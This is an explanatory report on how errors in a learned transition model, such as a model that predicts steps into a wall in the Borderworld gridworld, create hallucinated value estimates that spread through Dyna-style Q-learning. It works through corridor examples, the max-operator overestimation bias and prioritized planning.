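# How errors in a learned transition model corrupt value estimates in reinforcement learning, and why they persist

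## Q-learning, learned models and simulated experience

In reinforcement learning, an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns from rewards which actions to prefer. Real trials can be slow or expensive, so some agents also learn a model of their surroundings and practise on transitions that the model generates. Suppose an agent stands beside the west wall of a room, and its model wrongly predicts that a step west leads to a spot inside the wall. If the agent's estimate of the reward it could collect from that spot happens to be high, stepping west seems the best move. The agent walks into the wall, stays where it was, and tries again. Because it never reaches the spot, it never gathers the evidence that would lower the estimate. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, use this example,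 set in a small grid world called Borderworld, to show how a small model error can mislead an agent.

### The Q-learning update

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function $p$ and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0, 1)$. At each time step, the agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the walled room, the state is the agent's position and the actions are steps in the four compass directions. A step into the wall leaves the agent where it is with probability 1.

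A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The discount factor sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts in full if the very next action earns it, and for about 0.35 if it arrives ten steps after that. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on:

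$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1}+\gamma R_{t+2}+\gamma^{2}R_{t+3}+\dots \mid S_t=s,\,A_t=a\right]$$

An agent that knew the action values of the best policy could take the action with the largest value in every state, without looking ahead.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins devised in 1989, estimates those values from experience. After each transition from $s$ to $s'$ the agent computes

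$$\delta = r+\gamma \max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

and then changes one estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\delta$$

The sum $r+\gamma \max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ is the target, the value towards which the update moves the old estimate. The difference $\delta$ between target and estimate is the temporal-difference error. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much of that difference each update closes. If a neural network computes $Q$, the agent adjusts the network's weights to move $Q(s,a)$ towards the target, which also shifts the estimates for similar states.

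Only one part of the target, the reward $r$, comes from the environment. The rest is the agent's own estimate of the next state's value, and using it this way is called bootstrapping. Suppose a corridor has two cells, A and B, and a goal beyond B that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All estimates start at 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. When the agent first steps from B into the goal, the target is 1, and the estimate for that step rises from 0 to 0.5. The next time it steps from A to B, it receives no reward, but the target is now 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the estimate at A rises to 0.225. Value has spread back one cell, from B to A. The update at A would have been the same if the 0.5 at B had come from an arbitrary starting value instead of a reward.

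The max operator in the target picks the highest estimate among the actions at $s'$, on the assumption that the agent will act as well as it can there. If there are four actions and one has an estimate inflated above the rest, that estimate sets the target, however low the other three are. Noise in the estimates also biases the maximum upwards. If every action at $s'$ is truly worth 0 and the estimates scatter around 0, the largest will usually be above 0.

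When Q-learning keeps its estimates in a table, they still converge to the values of the best policy, provided that the step sizes shrink suitably and the agent keeps updating every pair of state and action. An overestimate at a state the agent can visit is usually temporary, because the agent goes there, receives less reward than expected and lowers the estimate. The convergence proof depends on those continued updates, but real experience provides none for states the agent can't reach, such as a position inside a wall.

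### Dyna-Q, line by line

Plain Q-learning makes one update per real step and learns almost nothing from many of those steps. In a maze where only reaching the goal gives a reward, value estimates that start at 0 stay at 0 until the first arrival at the goal. Dyna, a design from 1990, gets more out of each step. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes a single process that alternates between the world and a learned model of it, applying the same learning algorithm to real and "hypothetical" experience. The learned model is a transition model, also called a dynamics model or world model, which predicts the next state and usually the reward from a state and an action.

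Dyna-Q is the version of Dyna that uses Q-learning. In the form that Aminmansour and colleagues set out, the agent repeats the following loop:

1. It observes its state $s$, takes an action $a$, and receives a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$ from the environment.
2. It computes the temporal-difference error for this real transition and updates $Q(s,a)$.
3. It updates the model with the same transition. If the model is a table, the agent writes $r$ and $s'$ into the entry for $(s,a)$.
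4. It then makes $N$ planning updates. For each one it picks at random a state $\tilde{s}$ that it has observed before and an action $\tilde{a}$ that it has taken there before. The model returns a reward $\hat{r}$ and a next state $\hat{s}$, and the agent applies the Q-learning update to them:

$$Q(\tilde{s},\tilde{a})\leftarrow Q(\tilde{s},\tilde{a})+\alpha\left[\hat{r}+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(\hat{s},a')-Q(\tilde{s},\tilde{a})\right]$$

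The fourth step uses the same formula as the second, with different inputs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) emphasizes, as its central point about Dyna, that the two kinds of update differ only in where the transition came from. The updated value of $Q$ therefore doesn't show whether a real or a simulated step changed it.

Planning updates can make learning much faster. Rawat ran Dyna-Q in a maze of 6 by 9 cells with a wall across it, a single opening in the wall and a reward of 1 at the goal. Over each agent's first 1,000 real steps, averaged across 30 runs, an agent without planning updates reached the goal 2.9 times. An agent with 5 planning updates per real step reached it 34.4 times, and one with 50 reached it 42.2 times. Between real steps, the planning agents carried the value of the goal back through cells they had already crossed.

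Each planning update changes the estimate at $\tilde{s}$, a state the agent has really been in. It uses the estimate at $\hat{s}$, the simulated next state, to compute the target, but leaves that estimate unchanged. This does no harm if $\hat{s}$ is a cell the agent has visited, since that cell is also in the pool of starting states and its estimate gets updates of its own. But if $\hat{s}$ is a spot inside the wall, and the agent stores its values in a table, the estimate there keeps its initial value no matter how often the agent reads it, because the algorithm never updates it.

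This holds for the original algorithm, which never feeds the model its own predictions. Many later versions chain simulated transitions into a rollout, in which the state predicted at one step is the starting point of the next. One example is Model-Based Policy Optimization, a widely studied method from 2019. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) describes how the method trains an ensemble of neural networks as its model, generates short rollouts that branch off from stored real states, and mixes the results with real data to train a policy network and a value network. Some simulated states in a rollout do get updates, but those updates are based on simulated transitions.

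### Remembered transitions and predicted ones

Sutton's experiments used small mazes and stored everything in tables. In a deterministic world that does not change, a table of remembered transitions is right wherever it has an entry, because the same action in the same state always has the same result. After the agent bumps into a wall once, the table holds the entry "step west from here: no reward, same position". A planning update on that entry has the target $\gamma \max_{a'}Q(s,a')$, which is the agent's best estimate for its current position, discounted by $\gamma$. If the best action there has an estimate of 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the step into the wall has a target of 0.72. As long as the estimates are positive, repeated updates therefore bring the estimate for the bump below that of the best alternative, and the agent has no reason to choose it.

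A table can go out of date. In Rawat's maze, the opening moved to the other end of the wall after 1,000 steps, without any signal to the agent. Over the next 2,000 steps, the agent with 50 planning updates reached the goal only 9.8 more times. If the agent had earlier bumped into the wall where the new opening appeared, its table still recorded that step as blocked. A table like this can be wrong about which state follows which, but every state it returns is one the agent once occupied.

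Designs differ in how they handle actions that have no entry in the table. The loop above never needs a missing entry, because it only picks actions that the agent has already taken in the chosen state. Sutton let his Dyna-Q agents simulate untried actions too, and assumed that such an action gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged. That assumption was often false, since most untried steps in a maze would move the agent to a different position. But the error was safe, because the simulated next state was still a position the agent had really been in.

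A neural network returns a next state for every state and action the agent feeds into it, even when the training data contained nothing similar, and its output need not match any state in the data. In their experiments, Aminmansour and colleagues simulate every action in a state during planning, so the model also has to predict the results of actions the agent may never have tried there. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that Dyna typically learns to generate transitions only from states the agent has visited. Those simulated transitions can still end in states unlike any the agent has visited.

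Experience replay, which Long-Ji Lin described in 1992, stores real transitions and repeats the Q-learning update on them, so every next state it uses came from the environment. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) point out that a model would give the same updates as replay if it reproduced the observed transitions perfectly and the agent used it only from observed states. Unlike replay, a learned model can also predict transitions for states and actions outside the memory, but those predictions may be wrong.

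### Real, simulated and hallucinated states

The vocabulary for these false answers varies from paper to paper. The terms below have fixed meanings from here on.

| Term | Meaning | In the walled room |
|---|---|---|
| Real state | A state the agent has observed in the environment | A spot on the floor where it has stood |
| Simulated state | A state that the transition model produced | Whatever position the model returns for a step west |
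| Unreachable state | A state to which no sequence of actions leads in the real environment | A spot inside the wall |
| Hallucinated state | A simulated state that is unreachable or does not exist in the environment | The spot inside the wall, once the model has predicted it |
| Hallucinated value | The value estimate of a simulated state that real experience has never, or hardly ever, updated | The estimate at that spot |

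A simulated state may coincide with a real one, and usually does if the model is good. An unreachable state can look ordinary. A spot inside the wall has coordinates like any other, and a value network will output a value for it. Other hallucinated states correspond to nothing, such as a predicted video frame that no position in the game could produce. A state the agent has not visited may still be reachable, such as an unexplored corner of the room. The agent's data contain no visits to that corner or to the inside of the wall, so they can't be used to determine which of the two is reachable.

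The word "hallucinate" is common in this literature. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) write that learned models "inevitably hallucinate infeasible targets". Their "targets" are states that a planning agent might aim for, whereas this report uses "target" only for the number that an update moves towards.

A hallucinated value is an estimate with little or no experience behind it. By luck it may be close to the truth, or so low that it never affects a decision. Aminmansour and colleagues apply the term to states that the agent cannot reach and also to those it rarely reaches, because a few updates may leave an estimate nearly as arbitrary as none. Their hallucinated value hypothesis is that planning updates which move the values of real states towards those of simulated states impede learning a good policy. How much harm a hallucinated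 value does depends on its size, which depends on how the agent's value function was initialised and how it generalises from visited states.

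## How a neural network comes to predict impossible moves

### The wall in Borderworld

Borderworld is a square grid with a goal in the centre and a border of cells around the edge. The agent never starts in the border, and no action takes it there. The state is a pair of coordinates $(x,y)$, the agent's column and row, and the actions are steps North, East, South and West. The reward is 1 for entering the goal and 0 for every other step. *Chasing Hallucinated Value* (Jafferjee, 2020) introduced the grid as Bordered Gridworld. In the experiments of Aminmansour and colleagues, the grid measures 42 by 42 cells.

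Almost everywhere on the floor, a step West lowers $x$ by one and leaves $y$ unchanged. For example, the agent moves from (3,1) to (2,1). The network fits a single function to all the transitions it is trained on, and "subtract one from $x$" fits nearly all of them. Beside the west wall, the same rule gives a cell inside the border. The state consists of two coordinates and doesn't include the walls, so the network can learn where the wall is only from transitions in which the agent bumped into it.

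Aminmansour and colleagues think a network would probably make this mistake, but they did not train one on Borderworld. Instead, they added the false transitions by hand to an otherwise perfect model. Their experiment, described in a later section, therefore tests how the error affects an agent but does not estimate how often networks make it.

### How little the error costs in training

Researchers often train a transition model to minimise its mean squared error. They square the difference between each predicted next state and the actual one, and average over the data. Suppose the floor is 40 columns wide and the data contain equally many West moves from every column. One move in 40, or 2.5%, then starts beside the west wall. A model that always subtracts one is exactly right on the other 39 and wrong by one cell at the wall, so its mean squared error on West moves is

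$$\frac{39\times 0^2+1\times 1^2}{40}=0.025$$

A model that always predicted no movement would have an average error of 0.975. The model that ignores the wall has an average error more than 97% lower, even though it is wrong every time the agent touches the wall. A researcher who looked only at the average error would think it was a good model.

Real data seldom cover all states evenly. An agent that has learned to reach a goal in the centre rarely touches the walls, so its data contain few collisions, and these add little to the average error. Partly for this reason, Jafferjee collected training data for other tasks with an agent that picked a random action half the time, so that the data would include states a good policy avoids.

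Suppose the network responds only partly to the collisions. The table shows the next column that each of four models predicts for a step West. Column 0 is the border.

| Model | From column 1 | From column 2 | From column 3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True movement | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Always subtract 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.025 |
| Always subtract 0.975 | 0.025 | 1.025 | 2.025 | 0.0244 |
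| Subtract 0.5 in the two columns nearest the wall, 1 elsewhere | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.0125 |

Subtracting 0.975 gives the lowest error of any constant step, slightly lower than subtracting 1, but every position it predicts is fractional and so does not exist in the grid. The model in the last row halves the error by gradually reducing its step from a full step to none near the wall. However, it predicts non-existent positions from two columns, while the model that ignored the wall did so from only one. Reducing the average error can therefore increase the number of hallucinated states.

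A neural network can still represent Borderworld's wall exactly. The true next column is $\max(1,x-1)$, a straight line with one bend, which needs only a single rectified linear unit, the most common building block of modern networks. With enough collisions in the data and enough training, the error at the wall should shrink. It is more likely to persist where collisions are few or the walls have complicated shapes.

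Fractional positions can also come from chance events, and then more data do not help. Suppose the floor is slippery and a step West succeeds half of the time. The single prediction $\hat{s}$ that minimises the expected squared error is the mean of the possible next states:

$$\hat{s}=\mathbb{E}[S_{t+1}\mid S_t=s,\,A_t=a]$$

From column 10, the model predicts column 9.5. Jafferjee calls such a model an expectation model and notes that it may predict a state the agent could never be in. He used expectation models anyway because they are much easier to learn than models that represent each possible outcome.

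An average over pixels can hide an important mistake, just as an average over moves can. In *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces*, Holland, Talvitie and Bowling (2018) trained networks to predict the next frame and reward in six Atari games. Their model of Space Invaders had trouble predicting bullets. A bullet covers so few pixels that leaving it out adds little to the squared error. But the player can't score without bullets, and planning with this model worked especially badly.

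### Impacts and grasps

Walls are one example of a wider problem with sudden changes. When a falling object hits the floor, its velocity changes almost instantly, and two nearly identical throws can end very differently. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, argue that such behavior conflicts with how networks learn. Many functions fit the same training points, and the usual training methods tend to find the smoothest one. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, strengthens this tendency.

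The researchers first tested the idea on a simulated point mass that falls onto springy ground. For each of two ground stiffnesses, they trained 100 networks to take the mass's initial velocity and predict its velocity one second later. Each network learned from a different set of 20 noisy examples. With the stiffer ground, the networks' error against the true physics was about five times as large, and their predictions varied about four times as much from one network to another.

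A second test used a simulated cube, 10 cm wide, that tumbles to rest on the ground. Networks trained on 5,000 throws onto the hardest ground were less accurate at predicting the cube's path over a third of a second than networks trained on 50 throws onto the softest. Hard contact is inherently less predictable, because small errors in measuring the cube's position have larger effects. To separate this from the difficulty of learning, Parmar and colleagues also ran the exact simulator from the same noisy measurements. Its errors over the same period were at most a tenth as large as the networks', so most of the networks' error came from what they had learned. The experiment covers only one simulated object, which no robot was pushing or holding, but even the hardest ground let the cube sink in by 12 mm, and most real surfaces give far less.

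Building the structure of contact into the model can help. *ContactNets* (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020) trained a network to learn the distance between two bodies, which changes smoothly as they approach each other, and derived the sudden impact forces from it. After training on 60 seconds of real data, the method predicted realistic impacts in which the bodies did not pass through each other. But the designer has to know in advance what kind of discontinuity to expect.

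Robots that work from camera images also have to predict contact that may hardly show in the picture. *HiTac-WAM* (2026) points out that the timing of contact, the pressure and the first signs of slipping can leave weak or delayed visual traces, so that a failed grasp looks much like a successful one. *FeelWorld* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on prediction by training a video model, V-JEPA 2, on robot recordings of grasping and of plugging in a USB connector. The model's image error was 42.7% higher around the moments when contact began or ended than when the arm moved freely. A model that also received touch data had lower errors in both phases, and its error rose by about 20% at contact.

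The same study contains a real counterpart to the 2.5% calculation. Slips made up 0.93% of the frames, so a model that never predicted a slip would be right 99.07% of the time. The model with touch data was right 99.7% of the time but still missed about 15% of the slips. Ma and colleagues therefore judged it by measures that count only slips and false alarms.

Some of the resulting predictions are impossible. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) reports that models relying on vision alone are prone to predict that objects disappear, teleport or deform unrealistically when a robot handles them. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) used latent world models, which predict a compressed representation of the camera image instead of the image itself, to plan how a simulated robot arm should pick up a cube and carry it to a target. In the failures they inspected,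 one model, LeWorldModel, predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the gripper had missed it. Retraining on new rollouts made this error less common, as a later section explains.

Sommer and Schilling don't report how often the error occurs. One would expect to find it in failed episodes, because their planner searches for actions that the model predicts will succeed. The missed grasp also differs from the step into the wall, because the predicted state, a cube held in the gripper, is usually reachable with a better grasp. Only the move from a miss to a held cube is impossible. Real experience can therefore still correct the value of holding the cube, which it can't do for a spot inside a wall.

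### Errors that grow over a rollout

The model predicts the false step into the wall in a single prediction from a real state. Rollouts add a different source of error, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (Talvitie, 2014) describes how a flawed prediction, fed back into the model, causes further errors. This compounding error can ruin a rollout even if the model is almost always right about real states.

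*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) uses a small video game called Shooter to show how a model comes to predict impossible moves. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that slides back and forth. The model predicts every pixel of the next image from the current image alone. Since a still image doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving, the model can't predict the bullseyes reliably, though it can predict everything else perfectly.

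The player can score without hitting a bullseye, but a misplaced bullseye leads to other errors. The first predicted image contains one and so looks like nothing in the training data. The model's next prediction contains more errors, and within a few steps the targets themselves tend to vanish. This model had the lowest one-step error that any model of its kind could reach, yet it was useless for planning. Another model of the same kind made identical errors on real images, and so had the same one-step error, but it gave sensible predictions from flawed images and its rollouts stayed usable.

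Long rollouts also reach hallucinated states from more starting points. If a model ignores the walls of a Borderworld floor of 40 by 40 cells, a single simulated step can enter the border only from the 156 cells along the edge, about 10% of the floor. A ten-step rollout can enter it from any cell within ten steps of the border, which is 1,200 of the 1,600 cells. Once a rollout is inside the border, the model has to predict the next state from a position that appears in no training example. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) points out that it is also unclear what reward a model should assign to a state that never occurs.

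Talvitie's remedy for compounding error is hallucinated replay. The model and the environment start from the same state and receive the same actions. At each step, the model learns to predict the environment's actual next state from its own earlier prediction, however wrong that prediction was. This trains the model to recover from its own mistakes. In several examples in Talvitie's 2014 paper, planning worked with models trained this way and failed badly with models trained only on real experience.

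Hallucinated replay can penalise a perfect model in environments that involve chance. Talvitie gives the example of a coin that lands and then stays as it fell. If a perfect model simulates tails while the real coin shows heads, it will keep predicting tails, which is correct for its own input, but training will count each prediction as an error. Talvitie proves performance guarantees only for deterministic environments.

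In Borderworld, hallucinated replay would not correct the predictions that lead into the border. If the model predicts a step from column 1 into column 0 and the next action is East, the real agent, which never left column 1, moves to column 2. The model therefore learns that a step East from column 0 leads to column 2. That brings the rollout back to the floor, but a Dyna agent that simulates only single steps would still use the border cell's value in its targets.

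The best rollout length depends on the model. Holland and colleagues allowed 100 simulated steps for every real one and split them into anything from 100 one-step rollouts to a single 100-step rollout. With a network they had trained in advance, intermediate lengths worked best in most games. In Asterix, for example, ten rollouts of ten steps did best.

### Why generalisation can't simply be removed

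Rollout length matters even when the model makes no errors. Holland and colleagues also tested a perfect model, an exact copy of the game emulator, and single-step rollouts did worst in every game. In all but one game, they gave little benefit over extra updates on stored real transitions. One step from a stored state rarely leads anywhere new, and the agent gained most from simulated experience that differed from what it had already stored.

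Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, examine when a learned model can offer more than replay. They consider a class of deterministic environments that share a known reward function and differ only in their transitions. After the agent has collected a dataset $D$, there are two ways to narrow down the possible optimal value functions. One is to keep those that satisfy

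$$Q(s,a)=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

for every transition in $D$. Running Q-learning on replayed data until it settles does roughly this. Call the remaining set $H_B(D)$. The other is to keep only the environments that agree with $D$ and then work out their optimal value functions, which form the set $H_M(D)$. Young and colleagues prove that $H_M(D)$ always lies within $H_B(D)$ and is sometimes smaller, so going through a model can rule out more. But if the class includes every possible assignment of next states to states and actions, as a table does, the two sets are equal. A model that can't infer anything about one transition from another gains nothing over replay. The theorem assumes that the true environment belongs to the class, and it doesn't say whether a particular network will generalise correctly.

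One experiment used a maze of 3 by 3 cells with the goal in a corner. The training data covered every transition in mazes with one wall, but only some transitions in certain mazes with two walls. When the two-wall data contained only the moves along the path to the goal, Q-learning without a model failed, with most of its 30 runs choosing a wrong action in at least one cell. Agents that practised on a model learned by an ordinary neural network succeeded. When the two-wall data contained only moves from the cell farthest from the goal, agents that practised on ten-step rollouts still succeeded, but those that practised on single steps did not.

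The network in these mazes predicted almost perfectly what would happen at walls in arrangements it had never seen. Its input listed which cells contained walls, so it could learn the general rule that a step into a wall leaves the agent where it is. In Borderworld the input is only a pair of coordinates, and the rule that fits most of the data is wrong at the edge. Both networks extend a pattern from familiar transitions to unfamiliar ones, which gives a useful prediction where the pattern still holds and an impossible move where it doesn't.

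## How one simulated state changes the values of real ones

Van Hasselt and colleagues warn that planning one step forward with a poor model updates a real state's value using a misleading imagined transition. The size of the resulting error depends on the estimated values of the predicted state and the state the agent would really have reached.

### The error in the planning target

Let $V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)$ be the highest action value that the agent currently estimates in state $s$. Suppose an action in a real state leads to $s'$, but the model predicts $\hat{s}$. If the model gets the reward $r$ right, the planning target is $r+\gamma V(\hat{s})$, whereas the real transition would have given $r+\gamma V(s')$. The rewards cancel, and the difference is

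$$\text{target error}=\gamma\left[V(\hat{s})-V(s')\right]$$

If the model also predicts a wrong reward $\hat{r}$, the error grows or shrinks by $\hat{r}-r$.

The distance between $\hat{s}$ and $s'$ does not appear in this formula. Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the predicted state as $s'+\epsilon$ and point out that the effect of $\epsilon$ depends on its size and on how the value function behaves nearby. Where values change gradually, a small $\epsilon$ changes the estimate only a little. But they warn that a value function has no meaningful values outside its training data. The estimate for a spot just inside a wall can therefore differ by any amount from the estimate for the floor beside it.

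### A corridor with a wall at one end

A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east, with a wall at cell 0 and the goal at cell 6. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other reward is 0, and $\gamma=0.9$. Moving East has a value of 1 in cell 5, and this value falls by a factor of 0.9 with each cell farther from the goal, to 0.9 in cell 4, 0.81 in cell 3, 0.729 in cell 2 and 0.6561 in cell 1. Moving West from cell 1 leaves the agent in place, so that action has a value of 0.9 × 0.6561 = 0.5905.

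Now suppose the model is right about every move except West from cell 1, which it predicts leads into cell 0. The agent's best estimate in cell 0 is $u$, so the simulated target is $0.9u$ and its error is $0.9(u-0.6561)$. The next section covers where $u$ comes from.

With $u=1$ the error at the wall is 0.31. A model that was also wrong by one cell, but placed the agent too far east, in cell 5 instead of cell 4, would cause an error of only 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.09. With $u=10$ the error at the wall would be 8.4. No state in this corridor is worth more than 1, but a neural network can still output 10 for a cell it has no data on.

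The agent in cell 1 chooses West, toward the wall, when $0.9u$ exceeds the value of East, 0.6561, which happens when $u>0.729$. If $u$ is between 0.6561 and 0.729, the estimate for West is too high, but the agent still walks East.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, found another threshold below which errors do no harm. Their agent had to fetch a key, open a door in a wall and reach a goal on an 8 by 8 grid, using a perfect model with random noise added to its predictions. Noise in the agent's position and the other task-relevant quantities did no harm until it was large enough to change the predicted cell, and then the success rate collapsed. The state also included irrelevant details, such as a colour and the positions of two distracting objects. With noise only in those details, the agent succeeded in 97% of episodes. With a total error within 1% of that model's, but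 with noise in the relevant quantities too, it succeeded in 37%. Average error was therefore a poor guide to which errors affected decisions. The agent looked up state values in an exact table, so the experiment did not test the effect of hallucinated values.

### How the error spreads along the corridor

With $u$ fixed at 1, we repeat the planning updates until the estimates stop changing. The value of West in cell 1 rises to 0.9, replacing 0.6561 as the best value there. The model correctly predicts that West from cell 2 leads to cell 1, but the target for that step is now 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which exceeds the 0.729 for East. In cell 3, West rises to 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, but East is worth 0.81, so the agent still heads for the goal from there.

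| Cell | East, correct | West, correct | East, with $u=1$ | West, with $u=1$ | Preferred move with $u=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6561 | 0.5905 | 0.729 | 0.9 | West |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.5905 | 0.729 | 0.81 | West |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.6561 | 0.81 | 0.729 | East |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.729 | East |
| 5 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | East |

One false prediction has changed four of the ten estimates. East in cell 1 has gone up because its target now includes the value of turning round in cell 2 and walking back to the wall. The model predicts all of these transitions correctly except the step into the wall. Real experience spreads the error too, because the target for the step from cell 2 to cell 1 is also 0.81 when the agent actually takes it.

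How far the error reaches depends on two distances. Let $w$ be the number of steps that would take the agent into the wall cell, and $g$ the number that would take it into the goal. Heading for the wall seems to be worth $\gamma^{w}u$. Heading for the goal is worth $\gamma^{g-1}$, because the reward comes with the last step. The agent prefers the wall when

$$u>\gamma^{\,g-1-w}$$

In cells 1 to 5 the thresholds are 0.729, 0.9, 1.11, 1.37 and 1.69. With $u=1$ the condition becomes $w<g-1$, which no longer depends on the discount factor. In a corridor of 100 cells with the same flaw, the agent would turn to the wall from the first 49 cells.

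The problem can be worse on open floors, because they have walls on every side. If a model ignores all four walls of a 40-by-40-cell Borderworld floor with the goal at column 20, row 20, and the border values stay at 1, the rule gives a preference for the wall in 1,277 of the 1,600 cells, or 80%.

Aminmansour and colleagues observed this kind of contamination in their Borderworld experiment, where all estimates started at 1. After 100,000 steps, agents with three of the tested planning designs had high estimates for real cells near the border, although only the goal in the centre gives a reward. When these agents came close to the border, they walked towards it, "chasing hallucinated value". Outside gridworlds, *WorldSample* (2026), a study of learning on real robots, reports that adding generated transitions without selecting them can make value estimates far too high, though it does not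 trace this specifically to unreachable states.

### What a real bump into the wall changes

An agent that walks into the wall gets evidence against the false prediction. The real step ends in cell 1, so its target is $0.9V(1)$. But while West is the preferred move in cell 1, $V(1)$ is the same inflated estimate that the update is supposed to correct, so the real target is only 10% below that estimate.

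Suppose a share $m$ of all updates to this estimate are simulated and the rest are real. With small step sizes, the estimate $q$ settles where the two pulls balance:

$$q=m\cdot 0.9u+(1-m)\cdot 0.9q\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=\frac{0.9\,m\,u}{0.1+0.9\,m}$$

With $u=1$ and equal numbers of real and simulated updates, $q$ is about 0.82. This is well above the 0.6561 for East and just enough to keep the agent in cell 2 walking West, since 0.9 × 0.82 is about 0.74. The agent in cell 1 turns back towards the goal only if simulated updates make up less than about 21% of the total. Dyna agents often make several planning updates per real step, so the share can easily be higher. This calculation keeps $u$ fixed, and a later section covers whether anything lowers it.

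### How the max operator selects overestimates

The max operator makes $u$ more likely to exceed the threshold. Suppose the estimates for the two actions in cell 0 are drawn uniformly at random between 0.4 and 1. Their average is 0.7, which is too low to attract the agent. A single estimate has a 45% chance of exceeding 0.729, but the higher of the two has a 70% chance. With four actions, as in Borderworld, the chance would be 91%.

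van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove that this bias doesn't depend on where the errors come from. Suppose all $m$ actions in a state have the same true value $V_*$. The estimates are right on average across the actions, but their mean squared error is $C>0$. Then

$$\max_a Q(s,a)\ge V_*+\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

With four actions and a typical error of 0.3, so that $C=0.09$, the maximum is at least 0.17 too high.

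They also fitted curves to exact values at a few sampled states, one curve for each of ten actions, and left out different states for each action. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere, even though the samples had no noise. More flexible curves passed through every sampled point but made larger errors between those points, and the overestimates grew. A value network has the same difficulty at a hallucinated state, for which it has no samples.

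The operator then acts again, in the real state. If $u$ is high, West becomes the best action in cell 1 and its estimate passes on to cell 2. Otherwise, the maximum in cell 1 is still the correct value of East, and cell 2 is unaffected. A model with false predictions at many walls will therefore spread mostly the high values behind them. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) makes the general point that greedy action selection is more likely to pass on overestimates than underestimates.

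A uniform overestimate would do little harm, because the agent would still rank its actions correctly. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver note that overestimates are harmful when they differ between states and bootstrapping spreads the wrong ranking. The value behind the wall causes this problem because it raises the values of moves that lead towards the wall but leaves the value of East in cells 2 to 5 unchanged.

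Double Q-learning, a common remedy for overestimation, keeps two sets of value estimates. One picks the best action in the next state and the other supplies that action's value. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two such sets with a neural network on 57 Atari games. Their agent overestimated less than Double DQN, an earlier method that trains only one set, and outperformed it on 47 of the games.

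In the corridor, the remedy would only partly help. If both sets have independent random estimates for cell 0, as in the example above, the chance of a value above 0.729 falls from 70% to 45%. If every estimate starts at 1, both sets give the same target of 0.9, so the remedy has no effect.

*Common-Mode Errors Limit Low-Timestep Deep Spiking Q-Networks* (2026), a study of networks whose units communicate by brief pulses, gives the algebra behind this difference. It splits the error at the next state into a part that all actions share and a part that varies between them. The shared part is multiplied by $\gamma$ and added to the target in full, while the varying part affects the target only through the maximum. When the values of all actions in cell 0 start at 1, the whole error is shared, and the agent would walk into the wall even if the max operator had no bias.

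### When the agent plans first where errors are largest

The original Dyna-Q picks its planning updates at random. Many later designs queue transitions and start with those that have the largest temporal-difference errors, since a large error often means there is new information to pass on. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes a test in which prioritized sweeping, a method of this kind from 1993, found the best policy with about half the real experience and a third of the computation that Dyna needed.

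A false prediction can also cause a large error. If the corridor starts with correct values in all five cells and $u=1$, the simulated step into the wall has an error of 0.9 − 0.5905 ≈ 0.31. The other nine moves have no error, so the false step goes to the front of the queue.

Softer forms of priority also favour the false step. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) samples stored real transitions with probability roughly proportional to $|\delta|^{\alpha}$, and one version sets the exponent to 0.6 for Atari games. If an agent applied that rule to the corridor, and the nine correct moves each had an error of 0.01, the false step would receive 47% of the updates, compared with 10% under uniform sampling.

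Repeated updates usually shrink a large error. Here the error persists if the agent also keeps hitting the real wall. With equal numbers of real and simulated updates, the estimate for West stays near 0.82, between the simulated target of 0.9 and the real target of about 0.74, so every update has an error of about 0.08.

By default, the queue that Aminmansour and colleagues use accepts any transition with a priority of at least 0.01, so the bump goes in. When the agent takes the bump out, a design that simulates forward one step at a time tries every action from cell 1, where the bump ended. One of those actions is the false step West. The bump lowered the estimate, but it also leads to this planning update, which raises the estimate again.

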